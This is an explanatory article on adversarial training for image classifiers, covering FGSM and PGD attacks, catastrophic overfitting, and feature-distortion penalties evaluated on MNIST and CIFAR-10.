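# Adversarial training that makes a network's internal features less sensitive to perturbations: methods and results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

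## What is adversarial training, and why look at features inside the network?

Adversarial training trains a classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, to give the right label even when someone has slightly altered the input. An attacker with access to an ordinary image classifier can change every pixel by an amount a person would hardly notice and make the network mislabel an image it had labeled correctly, often with high confidence. An adversarial example is an input slightly changed on purpose to make a classifier get it wrong. At every step of adversarial training, the training program makes new adversarial examples against the current network and trains the network to give them their original labels.

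This procedure rewards only a correct final answer. Some researchers have also tried to act on the network's features, which are the values of the units or channels in the hidden layers between the image and the answer. They hope that a network whose features hardly change under attack will also keep its answer, though this does not necessarily follow.

### Two test sets and two accuracies

Most of the early experiments use two small collections of labelled images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) describes 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits, handwritten by Census Bureau employees and high-school students. Each is a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. MNIST is easy, since the best networks on its creators' list get only about one digit in 400 wrong. CIFAR-10 is harder. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) lists 60,000 colour photographs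 in ten classes, including airplane, cat, frog and truck, with 10,000 set aside for testing. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers.

An attack needs a limit on how much it can change an image, otherwise it could replace the image with one of a different class. The limit is usually a perturbation radius ε in the ℓ∞ norm, which is the most that any single pixel value may change, though the attacker may change every pixel at once. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the usual radius is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, or eight of the 255 brightness steps. The MNIST radius is nearly ten times larger, but MNIST pixels are almost all either ink or no ink, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) notes that people read the digits without difficulty at a radius of 0.25. If an attacker may change each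 pixel by more than 0.5, every image can become the same flat grey, and no classifier can tell them apart.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack at a stated radius. The definition includes the attack because a weak attack misses adversarial examples that a stronger one would find, which can make the network look much safer than it is.

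### The attacks, and training against them

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest attack in common use, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its true label, θ the network's weights and L the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction, so it needs only one gradient computation. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), FGSM lowered a normally trained MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

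Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one large one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the attack computes a new gradient at each intermediate image xᵗ. S is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection Π moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the nearest value within that limit. PGD usually starts from a random point within the same limit. For training, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of two brightness levels each on CIFAR-10.

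They also wrote down the objective that most later work starts from:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum in the formula is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation δ in S that maximises the loss on an image x with label y. The expectation averages this worst-case loss over images drawn from the data distribution D, and the defender's problem, the outer minimum, is to find weights θ that make the average small. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the weights by gradient descent on the attacked images. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds for a real network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

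If the inner maximum were exact, a small loss would guarantee that no allowed perturbation fools the network. PGD gives only a lower bound on that maximum, and FGSM gives a looser one. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM images, which cut its error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. But a network trained on FGSM examples can still fail under PGD. In *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained such a network on MNIST, and its accuracy was 94.9% under FGSM and 6.1% under PGD. Their CIFAR-10 network had 85.3% accuracy under FGSM and 10.4% under PGD.

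This failure is called catastrophic overfitting, and it is still easy to reproduce. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports two results for FGSM training on CIFAR-10. In the worse one, the network's accuracy was 75.43% on clean images, 94.22% under FGSM, and 1.49% under ten-step PGD. The network probably did better under FGSM than on clean images because of label leaking. FGSM computes its gradient from the true label, so the perturbation carries information about the label, and the network can learn to use that information instead of learning to ignore the perturbation.

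PGD training avoids the worst of this but takes more computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as a normal one. The PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept 98.8% accuracy on clean images, and its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40-step PGD, and 89.3% under 100-step PGD with 20 random restarts. The corresponding CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

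Results on CIFAR-10 have improved since then, but the problem is far from solved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 98 CIFAR-10 models listed at radius 8/255 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. The models average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy, and the most robust one reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. Robustness also lowers clean accuracy, by about 7.6 points on average compared with normally trained networks of the same or a similar architecture.

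Part of the remaining gap may be impossible to close. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people a small sample of attacked images that had fooled their best network and estimated that human accuracy under AutoAttack would be about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their labels. They also estimated that reaching 90% just by adding compute to the methods of the time would take around 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Their best network reached 74% after training on 300 million synthetic images. If scaling takes that much compute, it makes sense to look for problems inside the network that adversarial training doesn't fix.

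### How small pixel changes add up

Why should changes that a person can barely see matter so much to a network? Goodfellow and colleagues gave an explanation that needs only one line of arithmetic. Take a feature that is a weighted sum of the pixels, z = w·x. Adding a perturbation δ changes it by w·δ. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the attacker's best choice is to move each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and then

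$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} w\cdot\delta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

So the feature moves by up to ε times the sum of its absolute weights. For an MNIST image, suppose all 784 weights have size 0.05, some positive and some negative. With ε = 0.3 the feature can move by 0.3 × 784 × 0.05 = 11.76. Each pixel contributes just 0.015. (In a real digit the figure is lower, since a pixel that is already fully white or fully black can only move one way.)

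If random noise instead moves each pixel up or down by 0.3, the contributions mostly cancel and the feature typically moves by about 0.015 × √784 = 0.42, which is 28 times less than under the attack. Training on noisy images is therefore a poor substitute for training on attacked ones. Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks trained on noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples.

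The arithmetic is exact for a linear classifier. One that distinguished MNIST threes from sevens with 1.6% error had 99% error under FGSM at radius 0.25. It is much less clear whether the arithmetic explains deep networks. A network built from standard ReLU units divides the space of images into many regions and behaves linearly inside each one. The linear explanation assumes that an image and its adversarial version are in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, with more boundaries along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The sum above is therefore a good account of what can happen to a single feature in the first layer, but only a rough guide to what happens ten layers later.

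### What the network does with a feature that moves

Nothing in the min-max objective mentions a hidden layer. The loss compares the final prediction with the label, and any internal arrangement that gives the right prediction on attacked images will do. To talk about the inside, it helps to cut the network in two at some hidden layer and write it as

$$f(x) = g(h(x))$$

where h turns the image into features and g turns the features into a prediction. This splits the network's vulnerability into two quantities: how far an attack moves the features, which depends on h, and how strongly the prediction depends on those features, which depends on g.

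Suppose g is a weighted sum of the features. A feature that moves by 5 and has a weight of 0.01 changes the output by 0.05, while one that moves by only 0.2 but has a weight of 10 changes it by 2. Ranking features by movement alone would put the first ahead of the second, even though the second changes the output 40 times as much and should be stabilized first.

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, put the general relation in terms of Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, and for the two halves of a network

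$$L_f \le L_g \cdot L_h$$

If both halves stretch little, the whole network stretches little. Kumari and colleagues point out that the converse need not hold. A network can be steady overall even if h stretches a great deal, as long as g is insensitive to the directions in which h stretches.

How far features move also depends on their scale. If every feature is divided by 100 and the weights applied to them are multiplied by 100, the network computes the same function and is just as easy to fool, but its features move a hundredth as far. Any measure of movement therefore has to correct for scale, and any training method that rewards small movement has to stop the network from shrinking its features. Goodfellow and colleagues encountered the reverse problem in 2014. When they added perturbations of a fixed size to hidden layers during training, networks with unbounded hidden units learned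 activations so large that the perturbations were negligible.

A recent experiment shows that robustness may depend heavily on g. Most classifiers end in a fully connected layer, which scores each class by the inner product of the feature vector and a weight vector for that class. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced this layer in a CIFAR-10 network with a rule that picks the class whose average feature vector is nearest. Neither version had adversarial training. Under a small ℓ∞ attack, the usual version's accuracy fell sharply, while the nearest-average version's stayed high.

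Wang's explanation is geometric. In a normally trained network for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the angle between an image's feature vector and the weight vector of its own class averages about 67 degrees, so their inner product is small compared with their lengths. A perturbation a tenth as long as the feature vector, in the direction of the class weights, then changes the class score by about 25%. At the angles Wang measured for the distance rule, the same perturbation changes the distance to the right class by at most about 10%. This lower sensitivity also blurs real differences between classes.

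This result calls for some caution because the predicted class depends on the gap between class scores, which a relative change in one score doesn't measure. Networks that seem robust without adversarial training have also often failed against attacks designed specifically for them. Still, the experiment suggests that feature movement alone doesn't fully explain robustness.

### Error amplification

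The most influential reason for looking at h came from a failed defence. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained a separate network to remove adversarial noise from ImageNet photographs before they reached the classifier, the standard network Inception v3. On their direct attacks of radius 16 (on the 0 to 255 scale), it removed most of the noise, reducing the average pixel distance from the original image from 0.0437 to 0.0164. But the classifier's accuracy fell slightly, from 14.4% without the defence to 13.8% with it.

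To find out why, they measured the relative perturbation at each layer l,

$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(x_p) - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

where f_l(x) is the vector of features at layer l, x is the clean image and x_p a perturbed version. Dividing by the size of the clean features takes care of the scale problem. They averaged the curves over 30 adversarial images, built with a four-step attack on three networks together, and drew the same curves for denoised images and for images with Gaussian noise. The little that the denoiser had left behind grew from layer to layer. By the top of the network it was far above the effect of random noise and close to that of the full attack. Liao and colleagues called this the "error amplification effect".

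They then trained the denoiser with a loss that compared the classifier's output scores for the clean and denoised images instead of their pixels. Accuracy on the same attacks rose to 69.2%, even though the new denoiser's images were further from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the adversarial images had been. At the top of the network, however, the perturbation was now about as small as the one random noise causes. The 69.2% figure overstates the method's robustness because the attacks targeted the classifier without taking the denoiser into account, so the contrast between the two denoisers is the more useful result.

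Li and colleagues saw the same growth on MNIST and CIFAR-10 using a different measure, the squared change in normalised feature values. *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows a pair of images, adapted from work by Xie and colleagues, alongside their feature maps. The perturbation is invisible in the images but obvious in the feature maps.

I think error amplification explains less than its name suggests, if it is meant as a cause. An attack searches for perturbations that change the output, and any such perturbation must also change the features near the top of the network that determine the output. Growth through the layers is therefore partly just a description of a successful attack. The measurements do show that distance in pixels is a bad guide to damage, and they identify a place where a defence could intervene.

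### Ways of acting on features

The most direct response is to penalise changes in the features under attack. Li and colleagues, for example, add a term to the adversarial training loss that grows with the distance between a feature's clean and attacked values, and this term acts directly on h. The idea goes back at least to 2014, when Gu and Rigazio proposed such a penalty for each layer, and researchers have doubted it for almost as long. Liao and colleagues classed that early version as gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist.

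Other methods try to suppress the features that remain fragile. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) found that fragile variation survives adversarial training in weakened form. Its method flattens small fluctuations of each channel around its average in an already trained network, so that g never receives them. This raised the best AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28%, which is still the highest on Bunzel's list. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents a newer add-on and reports the highest AutoAttack accuracy among the plug-in defences it compares, under three training methods and with a modest loss of clean accuracy.

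Another approach leaves h alone and makes g more robust. Kumari and colleagues found that the later part of an adversarially trained network, when attacked directly at a hidden layer, is often much weaker than the network as a whole. They therefore also train with latent perturbations, which change the hidden values instead of the image. A last set of methods works on h again but compares features in groups, such as those of all the images in a class. These methods train the network so that the attacked group matches the clean one as a whole, even where individual images do not match exactly.

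## What does a penalty on feature distortion do?

Li and colleagues published one of the simplest feature penalties in 2018. In their main result, accuracy under PGD on MNIST rose from about 6% to 92%. It is hard to tell why the penalty worked, because the network they compared it with had probably suffered catastrophic overfitting.

### The penalty and the training loss

Take one feature in a hidden layer, and let z be its value on a clean image and z* its value on the attacked version of that image. Li and colleagues define the distortion of the feature as

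$$d = (z - z^*)^2$$

They measure both values after batch normalisation, in which a layer subtracts each feature's average and divides by its standard deviation, both computed over the current batch of images. A distortion of 1 therefore means that the attack moved the feature by about as much as it usually differs from its average.

The full training loss is

$$\tilde{J} = \alpha J(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha) J(\theta, x^*, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{L-1} \beta_i \sum_{j=1}^{h_i} d_{ij}$$

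where J is the ordinary classification loss, x the clean image and x* the attacked one. The double sum adds up the distortions of all h_i features in layer i, multiplies the result by a weight β_i chosen for that layer, and repeats this for each of the L − 1 normalised layers. Li and colleagues set α to 0.2, so the attacked image counts four times as much as the clean one. Without the double sum, the formula is FGSM adversarial training, which is their baseline.

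Each training step runs a clean batch through the network, builds FGSM images from the gradient, runs those through too, compares the two sets of features layer by layer, and updates the weights. The FGSM radius is 0.2 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10. The baseline needs both passes anyway, so the penalty adds little computation. PGD would have added a lot, so training used FGSM instead.

They report that the values of α and β matter a great deal and that larger weights on higher layers work better, but they give no figures for other settings. The three weights on MNIST are 1 × 10⁻⁷, 1 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁷. Of the eleven weights on CIFAR-10, the first two are zero and the rest increase from 0.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.8 × 10⁻⁷.

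Those weights are very small, even after accounting for the number of features they multiply. The first MNIST layer has at most 28 × 28 × 64 = 50,176 feature values, the second at most 25,088 and the last 1,024. Even if an attack changed the features so much that z and z* were unrelated, the distortion would average 2 and the whole penalty would be about 0.016, compared with a classification loss of 2.3 for a blind guess among ten digits. The last layer would contribute only about 4% of the penalty despite its larger β, because it has so few features. So either the code sums distortions over a whole batch without averaging them, which the paper doesn't specify, or a very small penalty had a very large effect. The second explanation is less surprising than it seems, for a reason given below.

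### Why the features need normalising

Without normalisation, a network could lower this penalty just by shrinking its features. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so halving the weights and biases of a ReLU layer halves all its outputs. Doubling the next layer's weights then keeps the network's output the same.

Suppose a feature has the value 3 on a clean image and 5 on the attacked one, so its raw squared distortion is 4. Halving the feature and doubling the next layer's weights on it changes the values to 1.5 and 2.5, which reduces the distortion to 1. The penalty is now a quarter of what it was, but the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. Halving the feature ten times in this way would cut the penalty by a factor of about a million.

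Batch normalisation prevents this because the standard deviation shrinks along with the feature. If halving the feature reduces the standard deviation from 4 to 2, the normalised distortion stays the same, since (2/4)² = (1/2)² = 0.25. Li and colleagues cite this as an advantage over an earlier penalty by Dong and colleagues, which used the unnormalised features of a single layer.

### What normalisation does not prevent

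The standard deviation comes from the whole batch, so a few unusual images can inflate it. If a feature is 0 for 99 images in a batch and 10 for the remaining one, its standard deviation is about 1, and an attack that moves one of the 99 by 0.5 causes a distortion of about 0.25. If the unusual image had the value 100 instead, the standard deviation would be about 10 and the same attack would cause a distortion of about 0.0025. The penalty would be a hundred times smaller even though the feature is just as fragile for the other 99 images.

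The penalty also doesn't cover the final weights, which turn the last hidden features into class scores. If each of 1,024 features moves by 0.1, the distortion is only 0.01. But if each feature also has a final weight of 0.05 with the sign that suits the attacker, the class score changes by 5.12. The small feature changes add up, which is also why small pixel changes are dangerous.

Li and colleagues also do not say whether the clean and attacked images share batch statistics, and the choice can change what the penalty measures. Take three clean images with feature values 1, 2 and 3, and an attack that raises them to 3, 4 and 5. If each set is normalised by its own average and standard deviation, the two sets become identical and the distortion is 0. Pooling all six values gives a distortion of 2.4, and normalising both sets by the clean statistics gives 6. With separate statistics, the penalty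 would be 0 for any feature that an attack shifts by the same amount in every image.

The choice of batch statistics can decide a result. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that networks whose weights were running averages of earlier weights did no better than chance when their batch statistics were out of date. Recomputing the statistics on 4,096 training images restored their accuracy.

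### The results

Li and colleagues trained three networks on each dataset. These are their accuracies, in percent.

| Training | MNIST clean | MNIST FGSM | MNIST PGD | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 FGSM | CIFAR-10 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.39 | 9.22 | 0 | 93.06 | 55.24 | 2.56 |
| FGSM | 99.32 | 94.92 | 6.12 | 87.55 | 85.26 | 10.43 |
| FGSM with feature penalty | 99.03 | 97.13 | 91.71 | 87.14 | 65.14 | 34.40 |

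Compared with FGSM training alone, adding the penalty lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point on each dataset. It raised accuracy under PGD by 86 points on MNIST and 24 on CIFAR-10. The features also moved less under PGD, even though the penalty compares clean images only with FGSM images during training.

Li and colleagues write that their method increases resistance to both attacks, and compared with normal training it does. Compared with FGSM training, however, it lowered accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10 by 20 points, which is odd because the network had trained on that attack.

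### Limits of the comparison

Li and colleagues compared their method only with normal and FGSM training, which are weak baselines, although PGD training was already available and they cite it. Their results therefore don't show whether the penalty improves a network that adversarial training has already made robust.

The radii also make comparison with other work difficult. On MNIST, PGD took 20 steps of 0.01, so starting from the clean image it could move a pixel by at most 0.2, while the usual limit is 0.3. On CIFAR-10 it took 12 steps of 1/255, and the paper doesn't state the radius. If the attack stayed within the 4/255 used for FGSM, then 34.40% accuracy is poor, because the original PGD-trained network kept 45.8% at twice that radius. If it could move the full 12/255, then 34.40% is quite good. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion,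 2020) reports 30.65% at 16/255 for ten-step PGD training, under a stronger attack.

Each setting also had only one run. This is a bigger problem here than in most machine learning experiments, because single-step training can succeed with one random seed and collapse with the next. One method in Pan's comparison averaged 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Li and colleagues also didn't run an ablation, which removes or swaps one part of a method to measure its contribution. For example, they didn't test a penalty on the outputs alone or on a single layer.

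### Had the baseline already collapsed?

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named catastrophic overfitting and described how robustness to PGD grows at first, then drops to nearly zero, often within one pass through the training data. Their plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 ended with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% under PGD. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes catastrophic overfitting as overfitting to the weaker attack rather than to the training images.

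When Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network collapsed, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, but its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. FGSM assumes that the loss is nearly linear around the image. The collapsed network's loss curved so sharply there that a single large step no longer led to an adversarial example, although many small steps still did.

The baseline of Li and colleagues fits this pattern, and their MNIST results are strong though not conclusive evidence of it. PGD could change each pixel no more than FGSM could, yet it fooled the baseline far more often. Most test images had adversarial examples within the radius, but FGSM missed them.

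On CIFAR-10, FGSM lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points compared with clean images for the baseline, but by 22 points for the network trained with the penalty. The 20-point fall in accuracy under FGSM can therefore be read as a good sign, because it means FGSM was finding adversarial examples again and the network was training on real ones.

The rival explanation is that the penalty mainly kept FGSM training from failing, and that most of the reported gain is the difference between a collapsed network and one that trained normally. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues published only final accuracies, which don't show whether the baseline was ever robust or when it stopped being robust.

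### Other ways to get the same gain

If the explanation is right, other methods that prevent the collapse should produce similar gains without touching hidden features. They do.

Vivek and Babu (2020) report the closest parallel in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*. They noticed that a network's outputs on FGSM images and on images from slightly different attacks stay close early in FGSM training, then separate when gradient masking begins. So they penalised the squared distance between the two outputs. One version compares the outputs on each FGSM image and on a second one that starts with a small random step. At radius 0.3 on MNIST, accuracy under PGD rose from 3.95% to 90.03%, almost the same jump that Li and colleagues saw. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it rose from 0.01% to 49.07%, while accuracy under FGSM fell from 98.54% to 56.38%.

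PGD training in the same experiments reached 91.18% and 47.92%. The output penalty raised FGSM training roughly to the level of PGD training but no higher, as one would expect if the penalty only fixes a flaw in FGSM training.

Vivek and Babu also ran the kind of ablation that Li and colleagues left out. Another of their penalties compares a single FGSM image per batch with a multi-step version of the same image. With the penalty, the MNIST network reached 88.76% accuracy under 100-step PGD. When they kept the extra image in training but dropped the penalty, accuracy was 0.97%, so the extra image alone clearly did not make the network robust.

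Their last penalty requires only that the loss be higher on FGSM images with a large perturbation than on those with a small one, which stops being true when the network masks its gradients. It doesn't compare features or outputs, yet it still gave 82.88% on MNIST and 40.13% on CIFAR-10.

Some remedies need no penalty. Wong and colleagues started FGSM from a random point within the radius and, with a suitable step size, raised accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 0.00% to 46.06%. On MNIST, the random start gave 88.77% at radius 0.3, compared with 89.90% for PGD training. The random-start result is close to the 91.71% of Li and colleagues, although it was measured at a larger radius and against a stronger attack. Even stopping training just before the collapse gave Wong and colleagues 38.86% on CIFAR-10, though clean accuracy was only 71.14%.

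The random start turned out to be a partial remedy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it protects training on CIFAR-10 up to 9/255 and fails at 10/255, and that it helps mainly by making the average perturbation smaller. Their own penalty, GradAlign, acts on the bending of the loss directly:

$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x, y),\; \nabla_x \ell(x+\eta, y)\big)\big]$$

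Here η is random noise within the radius. The cosine is 1 when the gradients at the image and at the noisy image point the same way, and about 0 when they are unrelated. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. Penalising that fall prevented the collapse at every radius tested on CIFAR-10, but training took about three times as long. Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, use latent perturbations to pursue the same straightness with less computation.

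### How steadier features could prevent the collapse

Even so, there is fairly good evidence that large distortion of the hidden features is part of the collapse, and that a penalty on it can work for that reason.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters. After the collapse, one filter had grown much larger than the others and become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. When they set that filter to zero, the cosine between gradients rose from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse. One noise-sensitive feature was therefore enough to ruin the network's robustness. They could not find such filters in deep networks.

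Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Overfitting*, measured the distance between clean and attacked features at five points in an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. At three of these points, the distance settled at a small value while training was stable and jumped when training collapsed. Even then, most channels changed little, but a few changed a great deal, and these few were the same from image to image. When Zhao and colleagues switched them off, the network recovered much of its accuracy on adversarial examples made against the intact network and lost little accuracy on clean images.

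They think the collapsed network uses those channels to detect the attack itself, which label leaking requires. To detect it, some features must respond very differently to the clean and attacked images. A distortion penalty discourages this difference, pushing the network back towards classifying both images by the same features.

Zhao and colleagues prevented the collapse at radius 12/255 by penalizing feature differences. At 8/255, where their training was normally stable, they triggered the collapse by rewarding large differences in the most affected tenth of the channels at one point in the network. These results are the most direct evidence that feature distortion helps cause the collapse and isn't merely a symptom of it.

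It also suggests that the choice of layer matters a lot. The preventive penalty worked only at the second of the five points, and only when its weight was large enough. Elsewhere the network collapsed anyway or never learned to classify. Li and colleagues spread their penalty over many layers but gave the first two CIFAR-10 layers no weight. Without an ablation, we can't tell which of the other layers were responsible for the result.

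Pan's experiments may explain how such a light penalty could be enough. He saved the weights every 100 batches during FGSM training. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. He then interpolated linearly from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but accuracy under PGD fell by around 70% or more in relative terms.

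So the ordinary loss is nearly the same for the robust network and the collapsed one. Where the loss is that flat, even a small extra term that is higher for the collapsed network could determine which way the weights move. Zhao and colleagues found that their penalty is close to zero as long as training is stable, so it would have most of its effect when the collapse begins. Nobody has checked whether the same thing happened in Li and colleagues' networks, but it would be consistent with the tiny weights in those networks.

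### What does not fit so well

The main evidence against the rival explanation is the small radius that Li and colleagues used. They trained at 4/255, while in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse at radii up to 6/255. By that standard, Li and colleagues' baseline should not have collapsed. However, they used a different network, and Wong and colleagues report that the learning rate schedule and the length of training can also cause this kind of collapse.

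The evidence for a collapse is weaker on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The baseline's accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 was 10.43%, whereas a full collapse usually leaves it close to zero. If PGD really could change pixels by 12 levels, some of the lost accuracy may come from testing the network at three times the radius used in training. The high accuracy under FGSM remains unexplained.

Not every form of regularisation keeps FGSM-style training stable. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), a network trained with plain ℓ2 regularisation still lost its robustness late in the run. If a distortion penalty prevents this collapse, it does so by restraining something specific that plain ℓ2 regularisation does not.

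The penalty's effect may also depend on what the attacked image is compared with. Li and colleagues use the clean image. Pan found that comparing outputs on the attacked image with outputs at the random point where the attack starts rewarded the network for flattening the gradient that the attack relies on, which destroyed its robustness. Zhao and colleagues used the same starting point to save computation, yet their penalty worked at one layer. The results may differ because Pan's penalty acts on outputs and Zhao's on hidden features, but no experiment has tested this.

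### Does the penalty add anything once training is stable?

*SORA* (2026) lists regularisation and random noise among the main families of remedies for catastrophic overfitting. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much a penalty adds beyond preventing catastrophic overfitting. In the benchmark results Pan reports for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, N-FGSM, which adds noise, reaches 47.77% accuracy under AutoAttack. FGSM-PGI, which penalises the squared distance between two outputs, reaches 49.89%. Plain FGSM training reaches 37.28%, even though the benchmark uses the best checkpoint from each run.

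By this measure, most of the gain comes from stable training, and about two points come from everything else FGSM-PGI does, including giving its attack better starting points. The comparison is loose, since the penalties act on outputs and the methods differ in several ways. Pan's own tests suggest something similar. A squared penalty on the difference between clean and attacked outputs was stable by itself but fell short of the best methods. Adding a second penalty, on the pattern of differences across the batch, made the network stronger, but half the runs collapsed. Pan had to reset the weights to their running average whenever robustness dropped, and the method then reached 50.45%, about the same as PGD training with averaged weights.

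A direct test of the 2018 method would be to add the same feature penalty to PGD training, where the baseline is already robust, and repeat each run with several seeds. Li and colleagues expected PGD to give more robust networks and steadier features than FGSM, but they did not run the experiment.

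## How have later methods matched the features of clean and attacked images?

Liu and JaJa (2018), in *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, came close to running that test by adding a feature penalty to PGD training. Accuracy under attack still rose, but by 3 to 5 points instead of 86. Most later methods also build on PGD training, so their gains are unlikely to come from preventing catastrophic overfitting. These methods differ mainly in which features they match and in whether they let the clean features move towards the attacked ones.

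### A feature penalty on top of PGD training

Liu and JaJa's loss is

$$L(\theta, x', y) + \lambda \,\|G(x) - G(x')\|_2$$

where x' is the attacked image and G(x) is the vector of features just before the final fully connected layer. The network learns to classify only the attacked image, and the clean image matters only through the penalty. Li and colleagues had spread their 2018 penalty over many layers and normalised each feature first. This one covers a single layer and uses raw feature values, so a network could lower it by shrinking those features and enlarging the final weights.

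On MNIST, Liu and JaJa trained with 40-step PGD at radius 0.3. Almost any λ between 0.001 and 0.1 worked well. With λ = 0.1, accuracy under PGD rose from 92.86% to 95.95%, and clean accuracy rose from 98.72% to 98.97%. However, the test attack used only five steps. On CIFAR-10, increasing the attack from 5 steps to 200 lowered the accuracy of their plain PGD-trained network by 11 points, so a five-step attack is a lenient test.

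The CIFAR-10 experiments are more informative because they separate the effect of the penalty from that of an attention module. The module weights each position in the last feature map according to how well its features fit those of the whole image, and the classifier uses the weighted sum. Background positions should then count for less. Liu and JaJa trained a small residual network with five-step PGD at 8/255 and got these accuracies, in percent.

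| Training | Clean | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 200 steps | Transferred PGD, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 80.79 | 49.89 | 38.64 | 56.49 |
| PGD with feature penalty | 79.52 | 52.35 | 43.70 | 56.25 |
| PGD with attention | 82.43 | 51.22 | 40.72 | 58.04 |
| PGD with both | 81.20 | 53.38 | 44.54 | 57.53 |

The penalty alone raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. Attention improved robustness less but raised clean accuracy, so combining the two gave slightly better robustness and clean accuracy than plain PGD training.

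The last column uses adversarial examples made against a second network trained in the same way. The penalty didn't help against these examples. It helped only when the attack used the network's own gradients, so an attack that needs no gradients would have been a useful check for gradient masking. The results are not a clear sign of masking, though, since masking usually makes transferred attacks stronger than direct ones, and the transferred attacks here were much weaker.

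Some of the penalty's gain might also come from slowing overfitting. A network three times as wide was less robust than the narrow one, with 37.20% accuracy under 200-step PGD, and Liu and JaJa attribute this to overfitting that early stopping could have prevented. If the penalty slows this overfitting, its advantage should shrink against a baseline stopped at its best point in training. But the wider network presumably overfit more, and the penalty gained only 3 points there.

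### Steadying only the most sensitive channels

Should a penalty cover every feature? Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, thought not. They treat each channel of a layer as one neuron and define its sensitivity as

$$\sigma_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\dim F_m(x_i)}\,\|F_m(x_i) - F_m(x_i')\|_1$$

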